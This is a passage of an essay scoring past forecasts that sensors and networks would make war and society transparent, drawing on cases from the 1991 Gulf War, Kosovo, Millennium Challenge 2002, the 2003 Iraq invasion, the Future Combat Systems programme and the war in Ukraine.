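# The track record of forecasts that information technology would make the world transparent

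## The forecasts and how they can be scored

Since the early 1990s, military officers, government officials, technologists and their critics have forecast that sensors, computer networks and stored data would leave little or nothing hidden. Some meant this as a promise and others as a warning, but both groups argued, in much the same way, that sensors would become cheaper and more numerous, networks would carry their data, computers would sort it, and eventually no army, citizen or coming event would escape notice. People now make similar claims about artificial intelligence, and knowing how the older forecasts turned out can help in judging them.

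The forecasts fall into three families. One concerns war, and its slogan is the "transparent battlefield", a combat zone where sensors make concealment and surprise very hard. In October 1995 the National Defense University published Libicki and Johnson's *Dominant Battlespace Knowledge*, a volume of essays named after the idea that one side would know nearly everything that matters in a combat area. In the foreword, the university's president, Lieutenant General Ervin Rokke, wrote that on tomorrow's battlefield American forces might "see almost everything worth seeing in real or near-real time".

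Other forecasts concern the surveillance of whole populations. In *The Challenge of an Open Society*, the opening chapter of a 1998 book, the science-fiction novelist David Brin described two cities "ten or twenty years from now" with a camera on every lamp post. He argued that no law would stop the cameras: "Light is going to shine into nearly every corner of our lives."

The remaining family of forecasts concerns prediction from large data sets. In June 2008 Chris Anderson, the editor in chief of *Wired*, argued that masses of data and applied mathematics would replace theories of human behaviour. In *The End of Science?*, a comment for Britain's Digital Curation Centre, Rusbridge (2008) called Anderson's article provocative and quoted its central claim: "With enough data, the numbers speak for themselves."

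### Five kinds of forecast

One sentence from any of these families can hold several claims of very different difficulty. Suppose a country fears that its neighbour will invade with tanks. A forecaster could promise its government any of five things:

1. A technology forecast is a claim that a device or system will exist and work by some date. Here, engineers will have put up a satellite that can photograph something the size of a tank.
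2. A visibility forecast is a claim that someone will see objects, movements or communications. The satellite passes over at the right hour, cloud and camouflage do not defeat it, and analysts find the neighbour's tanks near the border.
3. An intent forecast is a claim that someone will know what people plan or want. The analysts know whether the tanks are there for an exercise, a bluff or an invasion.
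4. A prediction forecast is a claim that someone will foretell future events from data. The analysts name the day of the attack.
5. An outcome forecast is a claim that seeing more will bring victory, safety or control. The country stops the attack.

Success at one step does not guarantee success at the next. A satellite can work perfectly and still miss tanks parked under a roof. Analysts can know a ruler's plan for war and still get the day wrong if mud delays the attack. An exact warning does not help a government that disbelieves it. A step can also succeed without the one before it. A spy in the neighbour's defence ministry can reveal the intent to attack without any satellite, and strong standing defences can stop an attack that nobody foresaw.

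Some of the forecasters of the 1990s made these distinctions themselves. Martin Libicki, in his essay in the 1995 volume, thought that seeing the enemy was nearly enough in a conventional war, because a tank's purpose is clear when it is somewhere no tank should be. In a guerrilla war, a distant sensor might pick out a pickup truck, which he called no mean feat, but a soldier also needs to know whether the people in it are armed and hostile. Libicki could think of no plausible wide-area sensor that would show that. He expected armies to go on relying on human informants, and he doubted that information technology would make informants much easier to recruit. His co-editor Stuart Johnson, summarising the essay, gave its forecast of the outcome: the United States could "probably stop most cross-border blitzkrieg-style attacks". Johnson added that a canny enemy would spread its forces thinly,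 so that precision weapons cost more than the targets were worth.

Anderson made a prediction forecast that set intent aside. "Who knows why people do what they do?" he wrote; it was enough that computers could track and measure what they did. A run of bad predictions would therefore count against his claim, but evidence that analysts misread motives would not. Brin's chapter combines a visibility forecast with an outcome forecast, since street crime has nearly vanished from both of his cities. The visibility forecast could still come true if all the cameras were installed but street crime continued.

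### Reference classes

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to a new claim to show how often such claims come true. A reader takes the share that came true as a first estimate for the new claim, then adjusts it up or down for how the new claim differs from the old ones. This restrains both enthusiasts and sceptics, who tend to treat the details of the case in front of them as decisive.

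Every claim belongs to many classes, and their success rates can differ widely. For example, the claim that within fifteen years software reading satellite images will warn of any invasion in time to stop it is a long-range technology forecast, a forecast about computers, and a promise to end surprise. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reviews earlier attempts to grade forecasts and reports very different success rates. The lowest it cites, 14 percent, comes from *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, 2013) and covers technology forecasts that looked eleven years or more ahead. Another study judged about 80 percent of forecasts made in 1967 about computers and communications in the year 2000 to be correct, compared with less than about half of those in other fields. A reader would therefore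 start by giving the satellite claim a 14 percent chance of being correct if they classed it as a long-range technology forecast, but about 80 percent if they classed it as a forecast about computers.

Some of that gap may come from how the forecasts were scored. Fye and three co-authors counted a forecast as a success only if the event missed the target year by no more than 30 percent of the time between the forecast and its target. A forecast made in 1990 for 2010 had to come true between 2004 and 2016. If the device arrived in 2018, the forecast did not count as a success, even though it would have been useful to a general who only wanted to know whether the device would ever exist. They also found that experts were best at judging whether an event would happen and quantitative methods were best for predicting when, which is a good reason to score the two separately.

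The starting date of a class also matters. In October 1969 General William Westmoreland, then the US Army's chief of staff, described a battlefield on which data links, computers and automated fire control would locate, track and target the enemy almost at once. *Gen. Westmoreland on the Army of the Future* gives his deadline: "no more than 10 years should separate us from the automated battlefield". He missed it by a wide margin. By Libicki's account, American forces in the Gulf War of 1991 had six months to prepare and fought in a desert with little cover, yet when ground combat began they had found and destroyed roughly half of Iraq's tanks and artillery and "precious few" of its Scud missile launchers.

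Westmoreland's 1969 forecast, a clear miss, counts if the class begins in 1969 but not if it begins in the 1990s. Including it is reasonable because he proposed much the same combination of sensors, data links and computers as the forecasts of 1995. Leaving it out is also reasonable, because the computers of 1969 were so weak that his failure may tell us little about later machines. Picking the start date after seeing the results would make almost any success rate possible. It is safer to choose the class by the kind of claim before counting, and to give more than one rate where the answer depends on the choice. The kind of claim matters most here because a good record for technology forecasts is weak evidence for an outcome forecast, even when the same general makes both in the same speech.

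### Rare things and false alarms

Many of the forecasts are about systems that would raise an alarm, such as identifying a man as a terrorist or a convoy as the start of a war, more than systems that would provide a picture. Three terms are useful for judging these alarms. The base rate is how common the thing sought is in the population searched. Most tank columns in most years are heading to a training ground, so the base rate of invasions among tank movements is very low. A false positive is a harmless person, object or event that a system flags, such as a military exercise flagged as an invasion. Precision is the share of a system's alarms that are correct.

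When the base rate is low, even a system that seldom errs about any single case can give mostly false alarms, because harmless cases far outnumber real ones. This problem affects every search for terrorists in phone records. A system might therefore catch every real attack and still be useless, because the officers on duty stopped listening to it months ago. A forecaster who counts only the catches leaves out the false alarms. How much precision a system needs depends on what follows an alarm. It may be tolerable for nine in ten alarms to be false if an analyst only takes a second look, but not if an aircraft drops a bomb.

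### The scoring rule

Scoring a forecast means settling what its author claimed, by when, for whom, and what would have counted as failure.

A forecast by General Ronald Fogleman, the US Air Force chief of staff, shows why the original wording matters. He told a symposium in October 1996 that the first quarter of the 21st century would bring the ability to locate, follow and aim weapons at "anything that moves on the surface of the Earth". Unlike most such forecasts, this one has a deadline, the end of 2025. Yet in July 2000, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) reported that the prophecy had "in a sense" already come true, because American forces could turn all their intelligence systems on one area and find anything of significance in it. This was a much smaller claim, limited to significant things in an area someone had already chosen. The same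 article reported that senior Air Force leaders thought the full version was at least a decade away, and that after the 1999 air campaign over Kosovo experts had to visit the wrecks to tell vehicles from decoys.

Critics can also score a forecast unfairly, by marking it down for failing to meet a stronger claim than the forecaster made. Fogleman's words most naturally mean that the Air Force could find any given moving object if it went looking, and they do not obviously mean that it would follow every moving object at once.

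The "for whom" part of a forecast affects its score. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as having arrived if a system anywhere in the developed world had passed its tests and demonstrations, was on sale, or was in use even as an experiment. That standard suits a technology forecast but not a forecast of American advantage, because a sensor that both sides own exposes both sides. Libicki anticipated this, and thought that being seen might change American operations more than seeing would. Brin's two cities have identical cameras, but in one only the police may look through them, while in the other every citizen may, and can also see into police headquarters. Counting cameras therefore could not show which city people ended up living in.

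Libicki's forecast is also specific enough to be proved wrong. He wrote that by roughly 2008 American forces should be able to detect large platforms and their movements in real time within a box 200 nautical miles on a side. These platforms included ships, large aircraft and, unless well concealed, probably tanks. He did not expect a sensor to tell a hostile infantryman from a civilian. His forecast would therefore have failed if an armoured brigade had crossed such a box unnoticed in 2010, but not if a squad of fighters in civilian clothes had done so. He also called his estimate the most optimistic one that was still plausible, and fair scoring should reflect that hedge by penalising a miss less and rewarding a hit less. Kott and Perconti removed such hedges, turning "possible, if research succeeds" into "will be available by 2020", which makes counting easier but is somewhat unfair to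 careful authors.

Without a fixed standard for what counts as a failed forecast, the same forecasts can receive different scores. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, Kott and Perconti (2025) graded 81 forecasts. The forecasts were 76 percent accurate by the average of expert marks, but 89 percent accurate if a forecast only had to identify a line of research that still looks promising. Kott and Perconti therefore give the figure as 76 percent or better, "depending on how an accurate forecast is defined".

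Forecasts without a date need separate treatment. Anderson named no year, and his condition of "enough data" means that any failed prediction can be blamed on too little data. Kott and Perconti left out undated forecasts, including a 1992 assessment by the defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich that they thought insightful and prescient. This rule makes their score more reliable but also biases the sample. They also left out statements too vague to check, such as "growing role of information", and forecasts about how armies would fight. The remaining forecasts are almost all about technology, so a high score for them is weak evidence about intent or outcomes.

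When a forecast gives no date, a scorer should first look for one in the plan or budget that came with it. If there is none, the scorer can test the claim on a case where its own supporters said the conditions had been met, such as a system they launched with the assurance that it had enough data. If there is no such case either, the forecast should be left out of the count. Later events can confirm an undated forecast but never refute it, so including such forecasts would bias the tally toward successes.

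Warnings raise the opposite difficulty, because the people who issue them hope to be wrong. In *George Orwell and the Self-Preventing Prophecy*, Brin suggests that *Nineteen Eighty-Four* may have helped prevent the future it described by turning millions of readers against Big Brother. He may be right, but the same argument would excuse any failed warning. A warning should get credit for preventing harm only where someone can identify what it changed, such as a law, a cancelled programme or a redesigned system, and ideally point to another country where nobody acted and the harm occurred. If people acted on a warning and the harm did not occur, it counts as neither a hit nor a miss, but if nobody acted and the harm still did not occur, the warning was wrong. Warnings also often contain a plain forecast about visibility ("the state will be able to follow every telephone"), which can be scored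 like any other.

Promises can also help bring about what they predict. Air & Space Forces Magazine called Fogleman's statement both a prophecy and a challenge to the Air Force's budget planners and technologists. If a chief of staff forecasts a sensor and his service then buys it, the forecast has come true, but he deserves less credit for foresight than an outsider would.

### Which forecasts people remember

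Failed forecasts make good stories that people retell for decades, while people forget successful ones once the predicted technology becomes ordinary. Brin's chapter reports that in 1995 Admiral William Owens, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, expected that within a few years a single soldier would be able to fly a camera drone that fit in the palm of a hand. His timing was too optimistic, but shops now sell such drones as toys, and hardly anyone thinks of them as a prediction that came true. In the same chapter, Brin describes as a novelty a service that let parents watch their child's nursery over the internet.

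A forecaster's fame can also make his forecasts seem more accurate than they were. In 2014 the press celebrated Isaac Asimov's forecasts of fifty years earlier as highly accurate, but Kott and Perconti knew of no one who had counted how many were right and wrong. They recommend grading many forecasters together, so that one unusually good forecaster does not set the expectation for all. They also acknowledge that their own work is incomplete because they did not count the technologies that arrived without anyone having forecast them.

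Any collection of well-known cases has this problem, and probably overrepresents failures, since a surprise attack or a cancelled programme is often what made the case well known. Such a collection can show how a kind of forecast goes wrong, or what it took for one to come true, but not how often either happens. Measuring that requires collecting every forecast in the documents of the time, including the dull ones.

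## American forecasts of near-certainty in war, and the army planned around them

The American military forecasts of the 1990s grew out of the Gulf War. In early 1991 a US-led coalition bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks, then drove them out of Kuwait in a hundred hours of ground fighting. Few analysts had doubted that the coalition would win, but many had expected a longer and bloodier war. Colonel John Warden, the lead planner of the air campaign, said it had opened an era of "hyper-war", in which American forces could find an enemy at any hour and strike with precision. Defence writers began to speak of a "revolution in military affairs", a change in technology, organisation and tactics large enough to alter how armies fight.

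In *Crack in the Foundation* (2003), H. R. McMaster, then a lieutenant colonel at the US Army War College, argued that the forecasters had misread the 1991 victory over Iraq. After the bombing, Iraq still had more than 1,750 tanks, 900 armoured personnel carriers and 1,450 artillery pieces. Large units of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, then turned west to meet the coalition's main attack, although some Americans had claimed that Iraq could no longer reposition its forces. McMaster preferred the explanation of the defence analyst Stephen Biddle, who had studied detailed records of the ground war and credited the result to American technology combined with Iraqi mistakes and a very large gap in skill. If Biddle was right, the same sensors would achieve much less against a competent army.

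Even some enthusiasts thought the coalition had seen the enemy clearly only for a short time. In Libicki and Johnson's volume of essays, Michael Sovereign of the Naval Postgraduate School wrote that the United States had come close to dominant battlespace knowledge at the start of the air war. But that knowledge had taken a long time to build up, and it decayed as soon as the bombing began, because nobody could be sure what the bombs had done.

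### Owens and the "system of systems"

In his introduction to Libicki and Johnson's volume, Admiral William Owens, the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, observed that the Pentagon was buying three kinds of equipment as if they were unrelated. Sensors would watch a wide area in all weathers. Networks and computers would turn their data into an understanding of the battle and match each target to a unit that could attack it. Precision weapons would then hit the target, and the sensors would check the damage, so that the next strike could begin before the enemy had recovered from the first. Owens called the combination a "system of systems", whose first two parts would produce dominant battlespace knowledge.

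Owens forecast that the United States would come to understand "everything of military significance" better than any opponent, wherever it fought. This understanding would range from target recognition by software to "knowledge of an opponent's operational scheme", so his forecast covered opponents' intentions as well as what could be seen. He named no year, but thought the country could complete the change early in the twenty-first century if it hurried.

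The other contributors were more specific about area and date. Their standard battlefield was a box 200 nautical miles on a side, about the size of Greece, which Martin Libicki used in his essay. Libicki and fellow contributor David Alberts both looked ahead to 2008, although Stuart Johnson's summary of Alberts's essay gives 2005. The revised edition of April 1996 gives no percentage of targets that American forces would see. In its boldest statement, Libicki found it "quite plausible" that they could detect, track and identify every specifically military vehicle in the box fast enough to destroy it. Sovereign defined the same term more modestly. Commanders would know where enemy units were, but not the position of each vehicle, and would know the location of moving units only from time to time.

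The forecast also became slightly less ambitious between printings. In October 1995 Libicki and Johnson listed "probably even small SCUD launchers" among the things American sensors should detect. Scuds were the ballistic missiles Iraq had fired from trucks in 1991. The printing six months later changed "small" to "large".

Owens answered five objections in his introduction, and two of his answers affect how his forecast should be judged. Critics said that opponents would adapt. Owens agreed that they would try, but argued that forces with better information would learn faster. Critics also said that war is always confused. He agreed, and wrote that the system "does not promise perfection", only enough reduction in confusion to give the United States a large edge over an opponent who lacked it. Given this modest promise, it would be unfair to count every surprise since 1995 against him. But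 the promise is hard to reconcile with his other phrase about understanding everything of military significance.

### The arithmetic and what it left out

The case for the outcome forecast rested partly on simple sums. In October 1994 Iraq had moved about 1,700 armoured vehicles towards Kuwait and then withdrawn them. Paul Bracken, a political scientist at Yale, asked in Libicki and Johnson's volume what would have happened if they had kept going. He assumed 200 American aircraft, each flying two missions a day with four anti-tank weapons, and a 50 percent chance that each weapon destroyed a vehicle:

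200 × 2 × 4 × 0.5 = 800 vehicles on the first day.

That is nearly half of the invading force, and no army keeps attacking after such losses. Sovereign made a more detailed calculation, assuming a larger Iraqi force and a new generation of weapons that found their own targets, and arrived at more than 2,500 targets destroyed on the first day.

Both calculations assume that the targets have been found. If the aircraft had good locations for only a quarter of the vehicles they were sent to attack, Bracken's 800 would fall to 200. Sovereign acknowledged that he had left out countermeasures, although he expected a real enemy to disperse its vehicles, attack the sensors and delay the flow of data. He also cited a Pentagon study of a similar invasion, which found that most of the vehicles would reach Kuwait despite high losses.

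Libicki's more basic worry was the volume of data. A single image of the whole box, sharp enough to show objects ten centimetres across, would take up about a hundred trillion bytes, and anything that moved would make it out of date. Sensors would therefore have to discard most of their data and report only what looked interesting. Libicki warned that such filtering leaves an army open to surprise, because it discards what nobody expects. His examples were the German attack through the Ardennes and the American landing at Inchon in Korea. He also expected an enemy who understood the sensors to hide soldiers in ordinary traffic and to fight in cities and forests. He still thought the United States would benefit on balance, since an army forced to fight that way would struggle to seize and hold a country.

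Commanders keep large reserves because they do not know what the enemy will do. Alberts, who directed the research centre behind the volume, argued that with near-perfect information they should reconsider this and similar habits, the conclusion that later mattered most to the army. In the same essay, he warned against relying on information at the expense of firepower, and added that shrinking budgets might leave no spare forces if the systems failed.

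Other analysts doubted that the sensors would be good enough. One was Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings, who later graded his own forecasts of military technology. His late-1990s essay *Beware the "RMA'nia!"* examined the Air Force's promise to find anything that moved, which by 1997 had grown to cover "anything of consequence", moving or still, anywhere on Earth. O'Hanlon thought that this might come true for tanks and ships but not for rifles, mortars in trucks, or fighters in a crowd. During the 1992–94 operation in Mogadishu, he reported, American forces spotted and destroyed only about 2 of the 60 mortars that fired. He also quoted Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, as saying that "we had information dominance in Somalia".

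### From seeing the enemy to predicting him

By April 2003, when McMaster wrote, the forecast had become official planning. He collected the definitions then in use, including one of dominant battlespace knowledge that covered the ability to predict "with a very high degree of confidence" what the enemy would do next and how combat would turn out. Some planners expected "predictive intelligence" that would let commanders "anticipate the unexpected". In the 1995 foreword, General Rokke had hoped that American forces would see almost everything, but had left open how they would understand it. By 2003, planners were assuming that sensors would provide understanding and prediction too.

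McMaster found the sharpest contradiction in *Joint Operations Concepts*, a Pentagon document on how American forces would fight in future. It described likely enemies as adaptive and hard to predict, and expected them to disguise their behaviour and avoid American strengths. Elsewhere it reduced the enemy to "a system of nodes and linkages" and assumed that American forces would win the contest for information. It did not explain how such an unpredictable enemy could become predictable. Some of the officers who worked on the document shared McMaster's doubts and removed the most extreme claims, but they could not remove the underlying assumption. McMaster wrote that when critics objected to "perfect" knowledge, the wording changed to "near-perfect" without any change to the plans.

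*Joint Vision 2020*, another statement of how the American services meant to fight, was more cautious. Air & Space Forces Magazine noted its warning that superior information was "transitory in nature" and no end in itself. The document also dropped a leading claim of its 1996 predecessor, that American forces could have the effect of a massed army with less need to assemble one.

McMaster's deeper objection, following Carl von Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century Prussian theorist of war, was that even a commander whose sensors show every enemy position has to guess whether an attack will break the enemy or enrage him. The enemy may not know either until the attack comes. This is a strong argument against certainty about intent and outcomes, but a weaker one against a forecast such as Bracken's, because a tank column that has lost half its vehicles in a day will probably stop however its crews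 feel.

McMaster also knew from experience how little a soldier may see. He had commanded a cavalry troop at 73 Easting, a tank battle of February 1991 that Jeffrey Cooper's essay in the 1995 volume cites as proof of the value of acting faster than the enemy. In a sandstorm that kept supporting helicopters away, his tanks came over a low rise and found a dug-in Iraqi force directly in front of them. They destroyed it within about half an hour, with better gunsights and much better training, but they had not known it was there.

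Michael Schrage raised a different objection in *War's Coming Digital Fog*, a 2001 review of Owens's book *Lifting the Fog of War*. Financial traders share nearly perfect data, he argued, and still disagree, since every trade needs a buyer and a seller. He expected generals with perfect data to disagree too. His main example was an accident in April 1994, when two American fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard, while an American radar aircraft was monitoring the airspace. An essay in the 1995 volume had suggested that better identification systems and automation might have prevented the accident. By Schrage's account, the helicopters' identification equipment apparently failed, which supports that suggestion. But a pilot also misidentified the helicopters and the radar crew had seldom trained as a team, so better equipment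 would have fixed only part of the problem.

### Scud launchers and decoys

The search for Iraq's mobile Scud launchers in 1991 was the first large test of finding targets that hide. It took place in open desert, and the coalition controlled the air. Iraq fired almost 90 missiles at Israel and the Gulf states. The launch crews hid under bridges and in culverts, drove out, fired, and left within minutes. American planners had expected them to move more slowly and use their radios more. The coalition kept aircraft circling over the launch areas at night and sent special forces to search on the ground.

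According to the Gulf War Air Power Survey, which the US Air Force commissioned after the war, pilots on patrol saw 42 launches but found the launcher well enough to drop a weapon in only 8 of those cases. Aircrews nevertheless reported destroying about 80 launchers, and special forces claimed roughly 20 more. The survey found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed even one. Many of the supposed launchers were probably decoys, fuel tankers or other trucks that looked like launchers on radar and infrared screens.

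The search may still have reduced Iraq's missile fire. Iraq fired nearly five missiles a day in the first week and fewer than two a day afterwards, probably in part because its crews had to spend more time hiding. If so, the forecast about the war's outcome was partly right, even though the crews could still hide.

The decoys also exposed a weakness in the plans for combining sensors. James Hazlett, another contributor to Libicki and Johnson's volume, imagined three sensors detecting the same Scud launcher with 50, 45 and 35 percent confidence. A computer combines the reports and orders an attack because the combined confidence exceeds the 55 percent the commander requires. This method works well if the sensors make unrelated mistakes. But a good decoy has the right shape, heat and metal, so it can fool all three sensors at once, and their agreement raises the combined confidence.

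Eight years later, NATO faced the same problem in Kosovo. For 78 days in 1999 its aircraft bombed Yugoslavia to force Serbian troops out of the province, mostly from above 15,000 feet to avoid anti-aircraft fire. The troops hid their vehicles in woods and villages and built false tanks, guns and bridges out of wood, plastic sheeting and scrap. The damage counts then fell with each closer look:

| Source of the count | Tanks | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
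|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon estimate at the end of the war | about 120 | about 220 | about 450 |
| NATO review, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Unpublished US Air Force ground survey, as *Newsweek* reported it in May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

NATO commanders disputed the lowest figures. Serbian troops had time to haul away damaged vehicles, so a missing wreck did not prove that the pilot had missed. The true number of tanks may therefore be well above 14. Even so, the highest count was more than eight times the lowest, so NATO did not know what it had destroyed to any useful degree of accuracy. Owens had expected sensors to show the effects of each strike far earlier and more accurately than before. Yugoslavia withdrew its troops anyway, under pressure from the bombing of targets in Serbia itself, the threat of a ground invasion and the loss of Russian support.

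### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002 the US Joint Forces Command tested its new ideas in Millennium Challenge, an exercise that combined real troops at training sites with a computer simulation. It involved some 13,500 people and cost about $250 million. The American side, Blue, had to subdue a hostile state on the Persian Gulf. Its staff used a large database of the enemy's political, military and economic systems, meant to show which attacks would change the enemy's behaviour. Van Riper, whom O'Hanlon had quoted on Somalia, commanded the opposing side, Red.

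When Blue sent Red an ultimatum, Van Riper concluded that an attack was coming and decided to strike first. He knew Blue would listen to his radios, so he sent orders by motorcycle courier and launched aircraft with light signals. Small boats tracked the American fleet from among the ordinary traffic in the Gulf. Red then fired more cruise missiles from land, aircraft and boats than the ships' defences could handle, and followed with attacks by boats loaded with explosives. The simulation recorded the loss of 16 to 19 ships, depending on the account, including an aircraft carrier.

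The organisers returned the sunken ships to service and continued the exercise. They also ordered Red to leave some air defences exposed and forbade it to fire on the aircraft bringing in American troops. Van Riper found that the controllers were giving his staff instructions, and he gave up command of Red partway through the exercise, which Blue won.

General Peter Pace, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs, defended the restart by saying that if Blue had stayed out of action after the first day, thousands of people would have sat idle for the remaining 13 days and the command would have learned nothing more. This is a good reason for refloating the ships, because the exercise had many other things to test and the real troops were available only on fixed dates. But it doesn't justify restricting Red, since both sides could have been left free to choose their moves after the restart. Joint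 Forces Command later acknowledged in its own report that the controllers had constrained Red until the ending was scripted in Blue's favour, so Blue's eventual victory is not evidence that its ideas worked.

Red's early success also calls for some caution, because the number of ships that sink in a simulation depends on how programmers have modelled missiles and defences. The better evidence is that Blue's staff did not foresee that Red would attack first, even though they had superior sensors and a detailed database of the enemy. Van Riper evaded the sensors by avoiding the radio traffic they were best at intercepting and using boats that looked harmless until they attacked.

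### The invasion of Iraq in 2003

The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003 with a much smaller ground force than it had used in 1991, and took Baghdad in three weeks. Owens's supporters could point to progress. More than 1,200 American and British vehicles and headquarters carried Blue Force Tracker, a satellite system that showed friendly units on a digital map. McMaster, whose study came out during the invasion, agreed that the clear picture of friendly forces and quick access to images had "vastly improved" how units moved and worked together. He also praised how quickly commanders turned intelligence into strikes on Iraqi leaders. When a sandstorm blinded pilots in late March, American aircraft kept destroying Republican Guard vehicles with radar and satellite-guided bombs, whereas bad weather had stopped many such attacks in 1991.

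Front-line units knew far less about the enemy. On 2 April an armoured battalion under Lieutenant Colonel Ernest Marcone seized a bridge over the Euphrates south-west of Baghdad, one of the most important objectives of the war. Marcone told *Technology Review* in 2004 that he had received almost no information about its defenders. That evening he learned from an intercepted message that one Iraqi brigade was moving towards him. Before dawn his force of about a thousand soldiers met three brigades, with 25 to 30 tanks, 70 to 80 armoured personnel carriers and at least 5,000 men. Heavy tanks, well-trained crews and air support were the main reasons his battalion held the bridge and destroyed much of the attacking force.

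Higher headquarters often had a much better picture than Marcone did. Much of the data failed to reach the front because fast-moving units outran their communications links, and some had to stop and set up antennas to download anything. Better radios could fix that, but they would not have helped the army identify the Fedayeen, irregular fighters in civilian clothes and pickup trucks who attacked American supply columns from the first week. Lieutenant General William Wallace, who commanded the army's main force, said in late March that this enemy differed from the one his staff had war-gamed against.

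Friendly vehicles are easier to track than enemy ones because they carry transmitters that report their positions, while enemy crews try to avoid being found. The success of Blue Force Tracker was therefore weak evidence that the army would get a similar map of the enemy.

### Future Combat Systems

By then the army had committed itself to building a force that would depend on such a map. In October 1999 General Eric Shinseki, its chief of staff, announced that he wanted the army to be able to put a combat brigade anywhere in the world within 96 hours. The army's main tank, the Abrams, weighs around 70 tons, and moving a brigade of them takes weeks. Shinseki's planners wanted a family of new vehicles weighing less than 20 tons each, light enough to travel in the C-130, an Air Force transport aircraft. No known armour light enough for such vehicles could stop a tank shell.

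Information was supposed to make up for the vehicles' light armor. Drones, robots and ground sensors would find enemy forces before they came within range, a network would send their position to every vehicle, and long-range missiles would destroy them. The army's slogan was "see first, understand first, act first, finish decisively". The crew of a light vehicle would survive because enemy tanks would seldom get the chance to fire at it.

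The vehicles' design therefore assumed that the visibility forecast would come true. If sensors miss one enemy tank in ten, the crew of an Abrams still has a good chance of surviving the encounter, as Marcone's battalion showed, but the crew of a 20-ton vehicle may die. A heavy army benefits from better sensors even when they work less well than promised. The light army needed them to work nearly all the time, including in towns, where the first sign of an enemy is often a rocket fired from a window.

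Full development began in May 2003. The programme included 18 kinds of vehicle, robot, drone and other equipment, joined by one network, for 15 brigades. The army expected to have the first brigade ready around 2010, at a total programme cost of about $92 billion. By 2006 the estimate had risen to about $160 billion and the date had slipped to the mid-2010s. The planned software grew from about 34 million lines of code to about 95 million. Libicki had warned in 1995 that the fate of large software projects "is always difficult to predict". Designers added armour to the vehicles as roadside bombs killed soldiers in Iraq, and the planned weight of each vehicle approached 30 tons, too heavy for a C-130 to carry usefully.

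Robert Gates, the secretary of defence, proposed cancelling the vehicles in April 2009, and the Pentagon ended the whole programme that June after spending nearly $20 billion. Gates objected to its central assumption, that low weight and better information would compensate for thin armour, because it did not reflect what soldiers had learned in close combat in Iraq and Afghanistan. He added that the programme had no place for the heavy, mine-resistant trucks on which the Pentagon had just spent $25 billion. The RAND Corporation's 2012 post-mortem, *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program*, also criticised the army for fixing demanding requirements, especially the C-130 limit, before it knew whether engineers could meet them together, and for starting full development with immature technology.

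The cancellation shows that the army could not produce the system on anything like the promised schedule. It leaves open whether information could ever replace armour, because the army never built the complete system or used it in battle. Some of the weight and cost came from ordinary bad management, which has ruined many military programmes unrelated to information.

### How the forecasts scored

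The technology forecasts were fairly accurate, apart from Future Combat Systems. Owens listed dozens of systems that were in service or on the way, and many became routine equipment. One of the two long-range drones on his list became Global Hawk, which flew over Afghanistan in 2001, but the Pentagon cancelled the other in 1999. American bombers first used the self-aiming anti-tank weapons from Sovereign's calculation against Iraqi vehicles in April 2003. The calculation also included BAT, a gliding anti-tank munition that never entered wide service.

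On visibility, the forecasters were right about friendly forces and increasingly right about large vehicles moving in the open, but wrong about hidden launchers, dispersed vehicles and fighters who looked like civilians. Libicki and O'Hanlon, however, had predicted that such fighters would stay hard to find. Libicki's forecast for 2008 was never properly tested, because no armoured army was fighting the United States that year. The nearest case, Marcone's bridge in 2003, came five years before Libicki's deadline and is only modest evidence against his forecast. After 2022, the war in Ukraine came much closer to a battlefield where both sides could see most vehicles near the front.

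Owens's promise that commanders would know an opponent's "operational scheme" failed in two important cases. Blue's staff misjudged Van Riper, and American planners did not expect the Fedayeen to fight as they did. Libicki had correctly predicted that sensors would reveal little about the plans of irregular fighters.

The forecast that enemy actions and combat outcomes could be predicted with confidence did worst. Official definitions included this ability by 2003, but there was no sign of it in either Millennium Challenge or the invasion of Iraq. Even Owens had not claimed this much in 1995.

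Better information probably did help a smaller American force defeat Iraq's regular army quickly, roughly as Owens and Bracken had promised, but it did not give the Americans control of the country. The insurgents who fought them from 2003 hid among civilians much as Libicki had described, though he had underestimated how much this method could achieve. More than 4,000 American service members died in Iraq. The narrower promise that information would keep lightly armoured crews alive was never tested in battle, and the army went to war in heavier vehicles instead.

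## How far the front in Ukraine became transparent

The forecasts of a transparent battlefield were most successful in Ukraine, about twenty years late. Russia invaded in February 2022 with long columns of armoured vehicles, but by 2025 a drone would probably find a truck driving towards the front, on either side, within minutes. The American planners of the 1990s had counted mainly on satellites, radar aircraft and large drones. In Ukraine, small drones did most of the surveillance. Many were built from hobbyists' parts, and both armies had millions of them.

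### The warning of 2022

American and British intelligence agencies foresaw the invasion. In the autumn of 2021 satellites photographed Russian units gathering near Ukraine, and American officials had secret intelligence about Russian leaders' plans. In December they told reporters that Russia might attack early in 2022 with as many as 175,000 troops. On 18 February President Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to invade within days and would attack Kyiv. The invasion began on 24 February.

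The Americans had therefore judged Russia's intent correctly, which is harder than observing its military build-up. France knew about the build-up too, but General Thierry Burkhard, the head of its armed forces, said afterwards that French intelligence had expected Putin to choose another option because conquering Ukraine would cost too much. French intelligence was right about the cost, but Putin did not share its estimate.

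American forecasts of the fighting were much worse. Officials warned Congress that Kyiv could fall within three days. Instead, Ukrainian troops stopped the Russian columns outside the city, and Russia withdrew from the area about five weeks later. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress that he had wrongly doubted Ukraine's will to fight. American analysts also overrated the Russian army. They could count its vehicles in satellite images, but the images could not show how badly its units would work together or that many of its soldiers did not know they were going to war.

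### How a drone crew finds and hits a truck

Ukrainian forces may first detect a Russian supply truck heading for the front from a radio signal, a microphone recording, a satellite image, or a report from an infantryman who hears its engine from his dugout. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) reports that the wait between commercial satellite images of the same place shrank from hours in 2022 to minutes in 2025. Some of these satellites use radar, which works at night and through cloud.

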